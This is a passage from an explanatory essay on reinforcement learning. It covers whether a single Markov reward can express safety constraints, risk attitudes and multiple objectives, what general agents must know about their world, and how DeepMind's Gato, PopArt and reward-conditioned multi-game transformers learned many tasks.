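| A | 1 | 0 |
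| B | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
| Fair coin: A or C | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fair coin: B or C | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The designers must choose A over B because B fails the safety rule. But a coin flip between A and C and a coin flip between B and C are both safe on average, so the designers choose the flip that includes B. Mixing the same option C with both A and B has reversed their preference, which violates the independence axiom.

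A weighted sum can't reproduce this pattern. If the reward is the main reward plus w times the safety score, A scores higher than B only when w is above 2, and the coin with B averages higher than the coin with A only when w is below 2. No other formula works either, because any u with u(A) greater than u(B) also gives the coin with A the higher average.

For a single robot in a single kitchen, the fault seems to lie with the designers' rule rather than the axiom. Suppose the robot has picked the coin with B, and the coin lands heads. It now faces B with no C left to balance it, and if the designers applied their rule afresh they would choose A, though all that has changed is that the coin landed in a way everyone knew it might. In an appendix, Bowling and colleagues propose a further axiom that rules out this reversal, on the grounds that the right thing to do after some history shouldn't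 depend on pasts that didn't happen. That seems right here, because a dangerous action is just as dangerous even if the coin could have landed the other way.

Averages make more sense for a fleet. If a company runs a thousand delivery vans under a legal limit on total emissions, the clean vans offset the dirty ones. But the total is then an actual outcome, and a reward that depends on the whole fleet's record can score it.

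### How much of the ranking a reward has to get right

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that whether a reward can express a task depends on what "express" means. If a designer only wants one particular policy to be optimal, a Markov reward always exists, as long as the policy always takes the same action in the same state. For example, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do. Alice could get her single lamp this way by settling for "kitchen on, hall off", but she would have to know which policy she wants before she writes the reward.

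They prefer a stricter standard, in which the reward has to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones, because a learning program rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment. The reward therefore has to rank the mediocre ones correctly too, so that the program can learn which are better.

By this standard, one Markov reward can replace several rewards only if the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. Apart from a few degenerate cases, this rules out putting safety first and using speed only to break ties, judging a policy by its worst score or by how many targets it hits, and maximising one reward while keeping another at or above a minimum.

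Skalse and Abate prove a similar result about risk. Suppose one policy reliably earns 5, and another earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious person might prefer the first. Economists model this preference by applying a curve such as the square root to the total, so that each extra point counts for less. Skalse and Abate show that when γ is at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can give every possible sequence of steps a return equal to such a curve applied to the first reward's return.

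This result can be reconciled with Silver and colleagues' claim that a single reward can represent an aversion to risk, if the reward function has access to the running total. A designer can then set the reward at each step to √(new total) − √(old total). Without discounting, these rewards add up to the square root of the final total, so the safe policy scores √5, about 2.24, while the gamble averages half of √11, about 1.66.

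The last kind of goal on their list, such as "always be able to return to where you started", is harder to express as a reward. A robot can satisfy this goal without going back, as long as it avoids places from which it couldn't return. A designer can list those places for one building and subtract points for entering them, but the list will be wrong for another building. Skalse and Abate prove that unless such a goal is trivial, no ordinary reward function expresses it in every environment. Abel and colleagues have a related result, that a task can be expressible in each of several environments separately even though no single reward works in all of them. Both results weigh against the idea of writing one reward and using it wherever the agent is sent.

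Machines can still pursue these goals. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for learning under constraints, avoiding risk and keeping options open, but these algorithms don't work by maximising the sum of one ordinary reward.

### One number or several

*Scalar reward is not enough*, by Peter Vamplew and eleven co-authors, argues for replacing the single reward with a vector that scores each objective separately. Part of the case is mathematical. Suppose a taxi can rush, crawl or drive moderately, and the scores for punctuality and comfort are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With a weight w on punctuality and 1 − w on comfort, the three options are worth 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two is always worth 5 or more, so no weighting selects moderate driving, even if every passenger wants it.

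This is a good argument against weighted sums but a weaker one against using a single number. If passengers want every trip to be tolerable, the designers can score each trip by the lower of its two marks. Moderate driving then gets 4 and the others get 0. This score is still one number, and computing it requires only a record of how the trip went.

The paper's argument about changing goals is better. Suppose an agent receives 7 points, made up of 10 for speed and −3 for noise. If its owner starts to care more about noise, an agent that saw only the 7 cannot tell which part of its behaviour to change. An agent that kept the two scores apart can learn in advance about trade-offs its owner might want later, and switch almost at once. Separate scores also help people find out what went wrong. The paper also imagines a parrot loose in an automated factory, where the system has never had to weigh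 an animal's safety against production. With separate objectives, the system could detect its uncertainty about the trade-off and hand the decision to a person, if there was time.

They also appeal to biology. Animals have separate drives for food, water, warmth and company, and the value of food rises when the animal is hungry. This is probably true, but it doesn't rule out a single reward, which can also depend on hunger if hunger is part of the state. They accept that evolution produced all these drives by selecting for reproductive success, so one objective can give rise to many. But they think building the objectives in directly is more practical than waiting for an agent to invent them.

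The taxi still has to choose one way to drive, so something has to rank the vectors, whether that is a formula, a program or a manager. If the ranking obeys the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, a single reward number can reproduce it, given enough memory. Bowling and colleagues similarly argue that vector rewards can express more than a single reward only by violating at least one axiom.

### Goals that people can't compare

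How much that matters depends on the axiom. David Abel, who co-wrote the theorem, has since argued for more caution about it. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object to completeness in particular. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they suggest that happiness and justice may have no common measure, and they ask how anyone would value a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. A reward function has to do so, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

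Being unable to compare two things is different from being indifferent between them. If Ana is indifferent between the walk and the breakfast, adding coffee to the breakfast should make her prefer it. If she can't compare them, she may still be unable to once the coffee is added, even though she prefers breakfast with coffee to breakfast without. No assignment of numbers can represent this, because both breakfasts would need the same number as the walk, and she would then have to be indifferent between them.

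The standard reply is that such preferences break completeness, an axiom of rational choice, and that Ana can lose out as a result. She might swap breakfast with coffee for the walk, since she prefers neither, and then swap the walk for breakfast without coffee, giving up the coffee for nothing. But she can avoid this by remembering what she started with and refusing the second swap, and it is not obvious that she is irrational for finding justice and happiness hard to compare. Completeness is probably the easiest of the five axioms to give up, and the mathematician Robert Aumann worked out a version of the theory without it in 1962.

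Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan also mention the Allais paradox, which concerns independence. In one version, many people prefer £3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of £4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000. The second choice is the first with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into both options, so under independence the preference shouldn't change. Unlike the square-root curve, this attitude to risk doesn't fit a single number even with perfect memory. Abel and his colleagues ask researchers to notice what they give up when they write down a reward and to stay open to other ways of stating goals, but they don't conclude that researchers should abandon reward.

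### What reaching many goals requires

These results concern what designers can ask for, while Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study what an agent must have learned if it can do what people ask. Here, a *world model* is a set of estimates of how likely each action in each state is to lead to each possible next state. Some researchers build agents with an explicit world model, while others hope to do without one. Richens and colleagues cite Gato among the agents that generalise across many tasks without an explicit world model.

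The agent's goal is either a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. A maintenance robot, for instance, might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. The depth n is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often as that agent on every goal up to depth n.

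The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which side it picks, without looking inside its network. Suppose someone wants to know how often a plate slips when a robot grips it by the rim. In a simplified version of the method, they give the robot the goal "either the plate slips at most 20 times in the next 100 grips, or it slips more than 20 times", and the robot's first move commits it to one side. A competent robot will usually choose the more likely side. Repeating this with numbers other than 20 shows where the robot switches sides, and so roughly how often the plate slips.

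If P is the true probability of some transition, the estimate recovered in this way is off by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.19 at depth 11, 0.06 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. So an agent that handles long sequences has to know its environment accurately, whether it learned from rewards or by copying demonstrations. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. At depth 101, the largest possible error for a one-in-a-thousand accident is nearly 0.005, about five times the accident's true probability, so the agent may have learned nothing about it.

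Agents that only ever pursue immediate outcomes are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can always choose the best next step while its behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is best, not by how much.

They also tested the method on a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely on some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions, but the recovered model was still accurate on average. It became more accurate as the agents managed longer goals. This is encouraging, though the environment was very small. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole state, but a robot can't see inside closed cupboards, for example. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims in its title to remove that restriction.

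The result gives some support to the first premise of "reward is enough", that doing well in a rich environment takes a lot of knowledge. But it concerns agents that can pursue many goals on request, so it applies most naturally to task-conditioned agents. A pebble collector with one fixed reward has only one goal, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about what it knows. The theorem shows that an agent's behaviour contains the information in its model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

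Reaching every goal in one environment doesn't prepare an agent for a different one either. Suppose a kettle's light and its heating element always come on together. A robot can make tea perfectly without knowing whether one causes the other, but it will need to know if somebody rewires the kettle. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in an unchanged one.

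### Who writes the reward, and whether an agent can learn from it

Even when a goal obeys all five axioms, somebody has to turn it into numbers. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that does this by sorting a person's preferences and finding the break-even points between them. It needs judgements about every pair of observation and action. Even black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels allow about 10³⁰ possible observations. No one can answer that many questions, so in practice designers write a short rule and hope it captures the goal, or train a model to infer the reward from a limited number of human judgements. Skalse and Abate note that most methods for inferring rewards assume a single Markov reward. If the person's preferences don't fit one, the method will still return a reward, but that reward will be wrong in places.

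A reward that expresses a task may still be hard to learn from, as the sparse reward for a spotless kitchen showed. Abel and colleagues tested how easily an agent learns from different rewards in 2021, on a grid of 12 squares with a flag, a fire and a wall, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. They chose two acceptable policies, both extremely cautious near the fire, and had their algorithm construct a matching reward. A standard learning program trained on that reward quickly found one of the two policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, it learned more slowly and settled on behaviour slightly different from what they had asked for.

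The constructed reward worked so well partly because it contained much of the answer. The researchers had already decided what the agent should do in every square, which was possible because there were only 12.

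## Gato, one network that copies hundreds of specialists

An agent can learn without a reward by copying other agents. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed et al., 2022) describes how DeepMind built Gato this way. DeepMind collected recordings of other programs doing hundreds of tasks, added a large amount of text and captioned images, and trained one network to predict the words and actions in them. In 2025, *Making Universal Policies Universal* still described Gato as the policy trained on the most diverse set of decision-making tasks.

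Rewards did shape Gato, but indirectly. They trained most of the programs that Gato copied, and they determined which recordings it saw.

### Words, buttons and torques in one sequence

Gato is a *transformer*, the kind of neural network that language models use. A transformer reads a sequence of *tokens*, which in a language model are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Reed and colleagues turned everything else into tokens as well:

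- Text becomes pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- An image becomes a row of square patches, each 16 pixels by 16. A small network turns each patch into a list of numbers, which takes up one place in the sequence.
- A button press becomes a whole number between 0 and 1,023.
- A joint torque (the twisting force at a robot's joint) starts as a number between −1 and 1. The researchers cut that range into 1,024 equal bins and numbered them from 32,000 upwards. A torque of 0.5 lands in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768.

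The numbers that represent button presses overlap with those that represent text, so Gato has to use context to determine whether a 3 represents part of a word or a joystick move.

In each step of a game or a robot's movement, the observation comes first, then a separator, then the action. When running, Gato produces each action one token at a time.

During training, Gato's context window holds at most 1,024 tokens. An Atari screen is split into 20 patches, so each step uses about 22 tokens and the window holds about 46 steps, or roughly three seconds of play at the 15 actions per second usual in Atari research.

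Gato has 1.18 billion parameters (individual weights). This was small even in 2022, when the language model GPT-3 already had 175 billion, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind*. Reed and colleagues kept Gato small so that it could react fast enough to control a robot arm.

Training took about four days on 256 of Google's chips and covered roughly 520 billion tokens. About 85% of the training mix was control data from games and robots, and the rest was text and images. One reader in the online discussion *"A Generalist Agent": New DeepMind Publication* (2022) put the cost at about $50,000 at public rental prices, compared with more than $11 million for PaLM, a language model that Google announced the same spring. But that estimate leaves out the cost of training the programs Gato copied. Many of them had each needed more than 100 million steps of experience, according to Oliver Sourbut in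 *Gato's Generalisation* (2022).

### The training objective

For each position in a recording, Gato gives a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights, written θ, to reduce this loss:

L(θ) = −Σ_b Σ_l m(b, l) × log p_θ(x_l | x_1, …, x_(l−1))

Here x_l is the token at position l in sequence b, and p_θ is the probability the network assigns to that token given the ones before it. The *mask* m(b, l) is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. Training therefore teaches Gato to predict text and the demonstrator's actions, but not the next screen or the next position of the arm.

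Suppose the demonstrator pressed "fire" at some moment in a game, and Gato gave that press a probability of 0.5. The press adds −log 0.5, or about 0.69, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the press adds only about 0.11. These numbers are the same whether the shot hit or missed, because the loss formula doesn't include the game's score.

Zhu notes that any policy can be viewed as an *action model*, which describes the actions that tend to follow a given history and task. Gato fits that description closely, but it never receives the task as a name or number, so it has to infer the task from its input.

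Gato can often identify its task from the screen, since Pong looks nothing like Space Invaders. But opening a drawer and pressing a button can look the same at the start, with the same simulated arm at the same table. The researchers therefore put a *prompt*, a piece of another recording of the same task, in front of a quarter of the training sequences. Half of these prompts came from the end of an episode, so they showed Gato the finished task. In the control tests, Gato by default received part of a successful demonstration as its prompt.

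A demonstration specifies Gato's task, but it gives Gato only an example to continue. A task-conditioned reward r_g(s, a) also takes the task as an input, and it returns a score that an agent can use to judge behaviour nobody has shown it.

### Where reward came in

Most of the recordings of simulated tasks came from specialists trained by reinforcement learning on the rewards of their own tasks. An Atari specialist, for example, learned from the game's score. People had written all of these scoring rules before Gato existed.

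Gato copied fewer specialists than it had tasks. One agent supplied the recordings for all 254 of its tasks in DeepMind Lab, a collection of first-person 3D worlds, after training on 18 levels. Other training data didn't come from agents trained on a reward. The text came from people, and a scripted bot produced the recordings for BabyAI, a set of tasks in which an agent follows written instructions in a small grid of rooms. The bot could see information hidden from an ordinary player.

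The researchers also used reward to choose which episodes to keep. They defined the *expert return* as the best average return that a specialist sustained over a long run of episodes, and they trained Gato on episodes that reached at least 80% of it. For the real robot, they kept only successful episodes.

This filter reduces the reward to a yes or no for each episode. Among the episodes it keeps, one that scored 410 counts as much as one that scored 500, and good and bad moves count equally. But the yes or no is still useful information. Suppose a specialist scores 100 in half its episodes and 0 in the others. Its average is 50, so the cut-off is 40, and only the episodes that scored 100 are kept. A network that copies those episodes can do better than the specialist did if the specialist's own choices made the difference, but not if the difference was luck.

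One participant in the online discussion called Gato a Decision Transformer. The two networks are similar, but Gato's sequences contain no returns, so a user can't request a high score by specifying a target return, as they can with a Decision Transformer.

### How well it did

Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated task it had trained on. They converted the average result to a scale on which a policy that acts at random gets 0% and the expert gets 100%:

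100 × (Gato's score − random score) / (expert's score − random score)

Gato reached more than 50% of the expert score on over 450 tasks. The paper's results section gives the total as 604 control tasks, but its table of training data lists 596 control tasks and 8 text and image datasets, which add up to 604. The text and image datasets have no expert score to compare Gato with, so the total should be no more than 596. The share is about three quarters with either total.

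The choice of tasks affects the headline result more than this slip does. DeepMind Lab supplies 254 of the 596 control tasks, and Gato averages over 90% of the expert's score there. Four versions of the Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies to balance and move, supply another 110. On the 51 standard Atari games, Gato averages only about 30% of the expert's score. A count that gave each domain equal weight would look less impressive.

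Gato did fairly well at following instructions. It scored 75% on BabyAI's BossLevel, compared with 77% and 90% for two earlier systems, each trained only on that level with a million demonstrations. (Sourbut complains that the paper calls BossLevel the most difficult task even though, according to its own footnote, Gato scored lower on others.) Gato was much weaker at conversation, and in one sample it named Marseille as the capital of France.

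Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. When the researchers trained a network of the same size in the same way on Atari recordings alone, it beat the average human on 44. At this size, then, training on many kinds of tasks made the network worse at Atari. The comparison doesn't show whether the other tasks interfered with Atari or just used up capacity and training time.

On the remaining 7 games, the programs that made the recordings had scored below the average human. The Atari network therefore beat the average human on every game where those programs had done so, and on no others. Silver and colleagues had predicted this limit for recorded data in 2021.

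Reed and colleagues trained versions of Gato with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters on the same number of tokens, and average performance rose clearly with each increase in size. The Decoder described the rise as linear, though three points can't show whether the line would continue. This experiment also used tasks from the training data, so it shows that a bigger network copies better, but not whether it is also better at new tasks.

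### Four tasks it had never seen

For that test, the researchers held out all the data for four tasks: moving a cart to swing a pole upright and balance it, assembling two parts with a simulated arm, foraging for apples in DeepMind Lab, and playing the Atari game Boxing.

In early experiments on new environments, Gato did not do significantly better with a demonstration in its prompt than without one. Ideally, it would have learned each new task from the demonstration, as large language models can pick up a pattern from a few examples. Reed and colleagues blame Gato's short context, which fits only a fragment of a demonstration because a single image can take up more than a hundred tokens in some environments.

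They used *fine-tuning* instead, which means training the network's weights further, here on a limited number of demonstrations of the new task. To find out what the earlier training contributed, they compared four starting points, all with the 364-million-parameter network to save computing. The first had trained on everything except the held-out tasks, the second on other tasks from the same domain, and the third on text and images only. The fourth started with random weights. The table shows how the first three did after fine-tuning.

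| Held-out task | Everything | Same domain only | Text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | best | second best | no better than scratch |
| Assembly | best, by a small margin | second best | worse than scratch |
| Apples (DeepMind Lab) | close to the maximum | close to the maximum | better than scratch |
| Boxing (Atari) | worse than scratch | worse than scratch | worse than scratch |

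The first two rows are the best evidence for Gato as a generalist, because adding data from other domains gave better results than using data from the task's own domain alone. The useful data may still have come from similar domains, since several of the others also involve simulated bodies and arms. In the apples task, adding the other domains gave no further improvement. Text and images did help there when the network had seen no control data, perhaps because DeepMind Lab's scenes look fairly natural, as the researchers suggest.

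Every kind of pretraining tested made performance on Boxing worse. Reed and colleagues suspect this is because the game's screens look too different from everything else. Sourbut takes the four tests to show that closely related training helps and that unrelated training has no effect or hurts. That is mostly right, but even training on dozens of other Atari games made Boxing performance worse, so "closely related" can't just mean "from the same domain".

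Sourbut also argues that four held-out tasks, only one of them from Atari, are too few to support a claim about generalisation. This seems right, because with one task per domain, nobody can tell whether Boxing is typical of Atari. He also notes that the reported score for each fine-tuned network is the best smoothed score it reached at any point in fine-tuning. This inflates all the networks' scores, though it probably matters less for the comparison between them.

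### The robot arm

Gato trained on data from a robot arm stacking a red object on a blue one. In tests on the real robot with shapes it hadn't seen, it succeeded about 50% of the time, against 49% for an earlier system built only for stacking. Gato was therefore about as good at this task as the specialist, even though the same network also plays Atari games and writes captions.

The researchers then changed the task to stacking blue on green. A person controlled the arm with a 3D mouse to record 500 demonstrations, less than three hours of data. They fine-tuned Gato on these and some simulated demonstrations of the same task, and it succeeded 60% of the time. A network that learned the new task from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts (0.5%). This network usually moved towards the blue object and sometimes put it on the green one, but almost never stacked them stably.

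This difference is large, and it is useful in practice because a company that wants its robot to do a slightly different job would much rather collect three hours of demonstrations than start again. But Gato had already seen thousands of successful stacks in other colours, while the network trained from scratch had never stacked anything, so the comparison can't show whether training on Atari, captions and conversation helped.

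Further experiments in simulation suggest that they didn't. Reed and colleagues fine-tuned several 364-million-parameter networks to stack new shapes, and the one trained only on stacking did best overall. A network trained only on the Control Suite beat the one trained on the full mixture before any fine-tuning, and again when there was plenty of fine-tuning data.

In this domain, the full Gato generally needed fewer new demonstrations than the 364-million-parameter version, and the smallest network was clearly the worst. This is better evidence than the main scaling experiment that transfer grows with size, because it measures how quickly the networks adapt to objects they haven't seen. However, those objects are still new shapes in a familiar task.

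### A generalist, or many policies in one file

Gato's critics think it is mainly an example of *distillation*, training one network to reproduce what many others do. The Next Web (2022) compared Gato to a console that stores 600 games, rather than one game that people can play in 600 ways. Sourbut, who says he is playing devil's advocate, argues that Gato is no more general than the collection of experts it copies.

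He guesses that the network learns to recognise the domain from features of the tokens, then switches to behaviour it has memorised more or less separately for each task. He proposes testing whether a simple classifier can identify the task from the network's early layers. The test would be useful, but a positive result wouldn't confirm his guess, because an agent that reused the same skills everywhere would also need to identify the task.

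If Gato compresses its specialists into one network, the result may not be small. Sourbut points out that DeepMind's first well-known Atari networks, one for each game, had about a million parameters each, so 51 of them would total less than a tenth of Gato's size. The comparison isn't like-for-like, because the specialists that Gato copied were newer and much better players, and Gato also does hundreds of other tasks. Sourbut asks how large those specialists were and how much compute they need to run, and expects Gato to compare mostly unfavorably.

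Distillation can be useful even without any transfer. The BabyAI bot needs information that an ordinary player can't see, but a network that copies its actions can learn to do without it. A network trained on a person's demonstrations with a 3D mouse can operate a thousand robot arms at once, which the person can't do. For somebody who already has a library of working specialists, a fairer test of Gato would be to fine-tune both Gato and the most similar specialist on the same demonstrations and compare how well they adapt.

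Gato's defenders were impressed that one network could learn the tasks at all. One participant in the online discussion concluded that anyone who can build specialists for hundreds of tasks can now combine them by turning their data into tokens and training a transformer on it. Another found it remarkable that adding tasks didn't reduce performance on the earlier ones. The first point holds up well, but the second is too strong, given the gap between 23 Atari games and 44.

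The bigger argument was about what would happen as the network grew. Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's creators, wrote on Twitter that "the game is over" and that the rest was a matter of scale. He counted better memory, more kinds of data and more efficient computing as part of scale, not just more parameters. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) was more cautious, concluding that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one network across tasks. It reported that Gato's creators hoped scale and better problem formulation would change this.

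Murray Shanahan, a senior scientist at DeepMind, was less sure than de Freitas, and saw very little in Gato to suggest that scale alone would lead to human-level generalisation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, quoted him in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence* and agreed, arguing that the strange mistakes of Gato and other large models called for a fundamental rethink. According to VentureBeat's *Is DeepMind's Gato the world's first AGI?*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also thought that scale would not be enough without new concepts, though he thought some of them might be close.

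In *The hype around DeepMind's new AI model misses what's actually cool about it* (2022), MIT Technology Review reports that Jackie Kay and Scott Reed, two of Gato's other creators, declined to make a prediction when asked about de Freitas's claim. In the same article, Jacob Andreas of MIT distinguishes "generalist" from "general", two terms that people in the debate kept confusing. Gato is a generalist because it can do many things, while a general system would adapt to tasks unlike those in its training. He thought researchers were still quite far from building a general system.

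Andreas's distinction fits the 2022 results. Gato clearly was a generalist, but it adapted unevenly and needed new demonstrations each time. The results don't show what a much larger network would have done. Gato's defenders were extrapolating from early signs of transfer in a small model, which critics pointed out were few.

### One network, hundreds of scoring rules

Gato shows that one network can learn usable policies for hundreds of tasks with different inputs, bodies and controls, though with some loss of skill. It doesn't show whether one reward could have produced those policies, because most of the specialists it copied had learned from separate rewards, and Gato itself wasn't trained to maximise any reward.

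Gato's success and its failure on Boxing therefore don't test the reward-is-enough hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, the pebble collector would learn engineering because engineering would earn it more pebbles. Gato stacks blocks because its recordings contain block-stacking, and without those recordings nothing in its training would have led it to stack blocks.

Gato weakens a different idea, that an agent needs a reward before it can do a wide range of things. Imitation was enough within the range of its recordings, but outside that range the lack of a reward is a handicap, because Gato gets no signal that an attempt went badly. If it drops a block, its weights stay the same, and a collection of successful episodes contains few examples of how to recover.

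Later researchers ran into the same problem. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes GEA, an agent that also covers robots, games and other control tasks. Its creators found that training on demonstrations alone produced a capable agent that rarely coped well with mistakes. They added online reinforcement learning, as *OmniActor* (2025) notes in its survey of such agents. Reed and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they had used pure imitation for simplicity, and that in principle the same network could also learn from rewards, offline or online.

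## Agents trained on rewards across many games and robot tasks

A network that learns from the rewards of many tasks has to deal with rewards on different scales. Gato avoided this problem by copying demonstrations instead of learning from rewards. Suppose a maze game pays 1 point for finding the exit, a pinball game pays up to 1,000, and one agent is trained to maximise the sum. Mastering the maze adds only 1 point, while raising the pinball score by 1% of its maximum adds 10. If the agent can't do both, it should improve slightly at pinball and never learn the maze.

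Even in a network large enough to master both games, the units of reward affect learning. Many reinforcement learning programs change the network's weights in proportion to the difference between the return and the forecast. An error of 100 points at pinball then moves the weights 100 times as far as an error of 1 point in the maze, so pinball dominates the training.

### Putting every game on the same scale

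A common way to handle games with different scoring scales is to clip every reward to between −1 and 1. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, point out that this changes the goal. If a pinball game gives 10 points for hitting a bumper and 500 for hitting a target, clipping turns both into 1, so the agent learns to hit things often instead of scoring well. Clipping also leaves total rewards unbalanced between games that give a reward every second and games that give one only at the end.

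Their method, PopArt, rescales the returns of each game separately:

1. For each game i, the program keeps a running average μ_i of the returns and a running estimate of their spread, σ_i (the standard deviation).
2. The network makes its forecast on that game's own scale. If its output is n, the forecast in points is v = σ_i × n + μ_i.
3. When the program has an estimate G of the actual return, it changes the weights in proportion to (G − v) / σ_i.
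4. Whenever μ_i or σ_i changes, the program adjusts the network's last layer so that its forecasts in points stay the same.

If returns have a spread of 0.25 in the maze and 250 at pinball, beating the forecast by 0.3 in the maze counts as 1.2, the same as beating it by 300 at pinball. Without the last step, the network would have to relearn its forecasts every time the scale changed. For example, if μ is 0 and σ is 100, an output of 1 means 100 points. If σ then rises to 200, the program halves the output to 0.5, which still means 100 points.

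Researchers can't choose the scale of returns for each game in advance, because it depends on how well the agent plays. In the experiments, the average return went above 2,500 in the Atari game Crazy Climber but never passed 15 in Bowling. In Q*bert, it changed by several orders of magnitude during training.

Hessel and colleagues trained one network by online reinforcement learning on 57 Atari games and another on 30 DeepMind Lab levels. The training program used each game's identity to pick its μ and σ, but the policy didn't receive that identity and had to recognise the game from the screen. In the table, 0% is random play and 100% is a human player.

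| Test | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, clipped rewards (median game) | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Atari, original rewards (median game) | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| DeepMind Lab (average level, capped at 100%) | 58.4% | 72.8% |

In the middle row, the agent trained on the original rewards without rescaling and learned nothing on at least half the games. When the researchers gave each game its own forecast without rescaling, the agent did slightly worse than the plain version, so the improvement comes from the rescaling. Even with a median above 100%, nearly half the games could be below human level.

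The agent came four years before Gato and had no demonstrations to copy. It used about 11.4 billion frames of play, as many as 57 separate agents of an older design called DQN would have used in total, and it outperformed those agents. So one network can learn dozens of games from reward alone.

With PopArt, however, the agent doesn't maximise one fixed reward function throughout training. PopArt roughly replaces the sum G₁ + G₂ + … with G₁/σ₁ + G₂/σ₂ + …. With the spreads above, mastering the maze now adds 1/0.25 = 4 to the total, and the 1% gain at pinball adds 10/250 = 0.04. At any given moment this is still a task-conditioned reward, but the divisors depend on the agent's own results and change as it improves.

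PopArt also builds in the decision that every game should have a similar influence on the network. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it would be a bad rule for a household robot, where washing a plate and not starting a fire shouldn't count equally. Multiplying all of one task's rewards by 1,000 doesn't change the best policy for that task, so the theorems on expressing a single goal don't determine how to weigh one task against another, and somebody has to choose the weights. A fixed reward such as pebbles avoids this choice in training because each ability is valued by the pebbles it earns, though users may not agree with those values.

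### Reward against imitation on the same recordings

Testing whether reward is better than copying requires giving both methods the same data. Lee, Nachum and colleagues at Google did this in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022), at about the time DeepMind presented Gato.

The training data came from recordings of DQN agents playing 41 Atari games. Each game had two training runs, and each run provided 50 saved versions of the agent. Each version contributed a million steps of play, for a total of 4.1 billion steps. The recordings therefore include unskilled as well as expert play. A transformer learned to predict sequences in which each step contains the screen, the total reward still to come, the action and the immediate reward.

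When the network plays, it first gives a probability to each possible future return. The program then raises the probabilities of the high returns and samples one, and the network predicts the action that usually goes with it. Suppose the network gives a 90% chance to a return of 40 and a 10% chance to 100. The program multiplies the odds of the higher return by e⁵, about 148, which raises its probability to about 94%. If the program samples 100, the network predicts the action a player would usually take before scoring another 100 points. If the network gives a return of 100 zero probability in this position, the program can't sample it.

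Like Gato, the program is trained only to predict. The reward shows how each recording turned out, and the program uses it to pick the better behaviour.

For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained the same network on the same recordings without the returns, making it a behaviour cloner. The version with returns did better on 31 of the 41 games. Its average score, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results, was 126% of human level, while the recordings averaged 101%.

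A network that copies beginners will play like a beginner, so to make the comparison fairer, the researchers also trained a smaller cloner on only the top 10% of episodes for each game. This helped the cloner, but a network of the same size trained on all the recordings, with their returns, still beat it. Weak episodes are evidently useful for training when the network is also given their returns, so Gato's filter may have removed useful data when it dropped them.

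The researchers trained the largest network only once. When they repeated the training with a smaller one, its five scores averaged 95% with a standard deviation of 5 points, so luck probably doesn't explain the main result. Specialists trained on single games still outscored every generalist.

They also held out five games and fine-tuned on 1% of the recordings for each. The network with returns adapted best on all five. The network trained from scratch used a different learning method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of pretraining, though the result looks better than Gato's on Boxing, where pretraining hurt.

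Other ways of using reward did badly on the same recordings. Conservative Q-learning, an offline method, predicts the return of each action and gives deliberately low estimates for actions missing from the data. Larger networks did not improve its results, and they did much worse on the held-out games. In 2022, it was fair to say that learning from reward beat copying only when the two methods were very similar.

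*Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models* (Springenberg, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2024) weakened that conclusion. The DeepMind system has a *critic*, which predicts the return Q from taking an action in a given state and task, and an *actor*, which is the policy. Training moves the actor towards an improved policy, which multiplies the current probability of each action by exp(Q/η) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two actions are equally likely and have predicted returns of 3 and 2, the improved policy picks the better one about 73% of the time when η = 1, and almost always when η = 0.1.

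Since the critic can only guess at actions missing from the recordings, it will overestimate some of them, and those are the ones that a policy chasing high forecasts will find. The researchers therefore combine two terms in the actor's training:

(1 − α) × (distance from the improved policy) + α × (distance from the recorded behaviour).

Setting α = 1 gives behaviour cloning, and setting α = 0 trains the actor using only the critic. To be cautious, designers can start a large training run with α near 1 and lower it later.

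The data covered 132 control tasks. It included recordings of Control Suite tasks that Gato had also used, and of real and simulated robot arms stacking objects. The network received a short label for each task, such as "humanoid.run", and for some tasks also a picture of the goal. Trained on this mixture of expert and poor behaviour, the actor-critic system outperformed cloning at a range of network sizes, and it improved with size much as supervised learning does. On a benchmark with a real robot, it matched the experts after learning from recordings of mixed quality.

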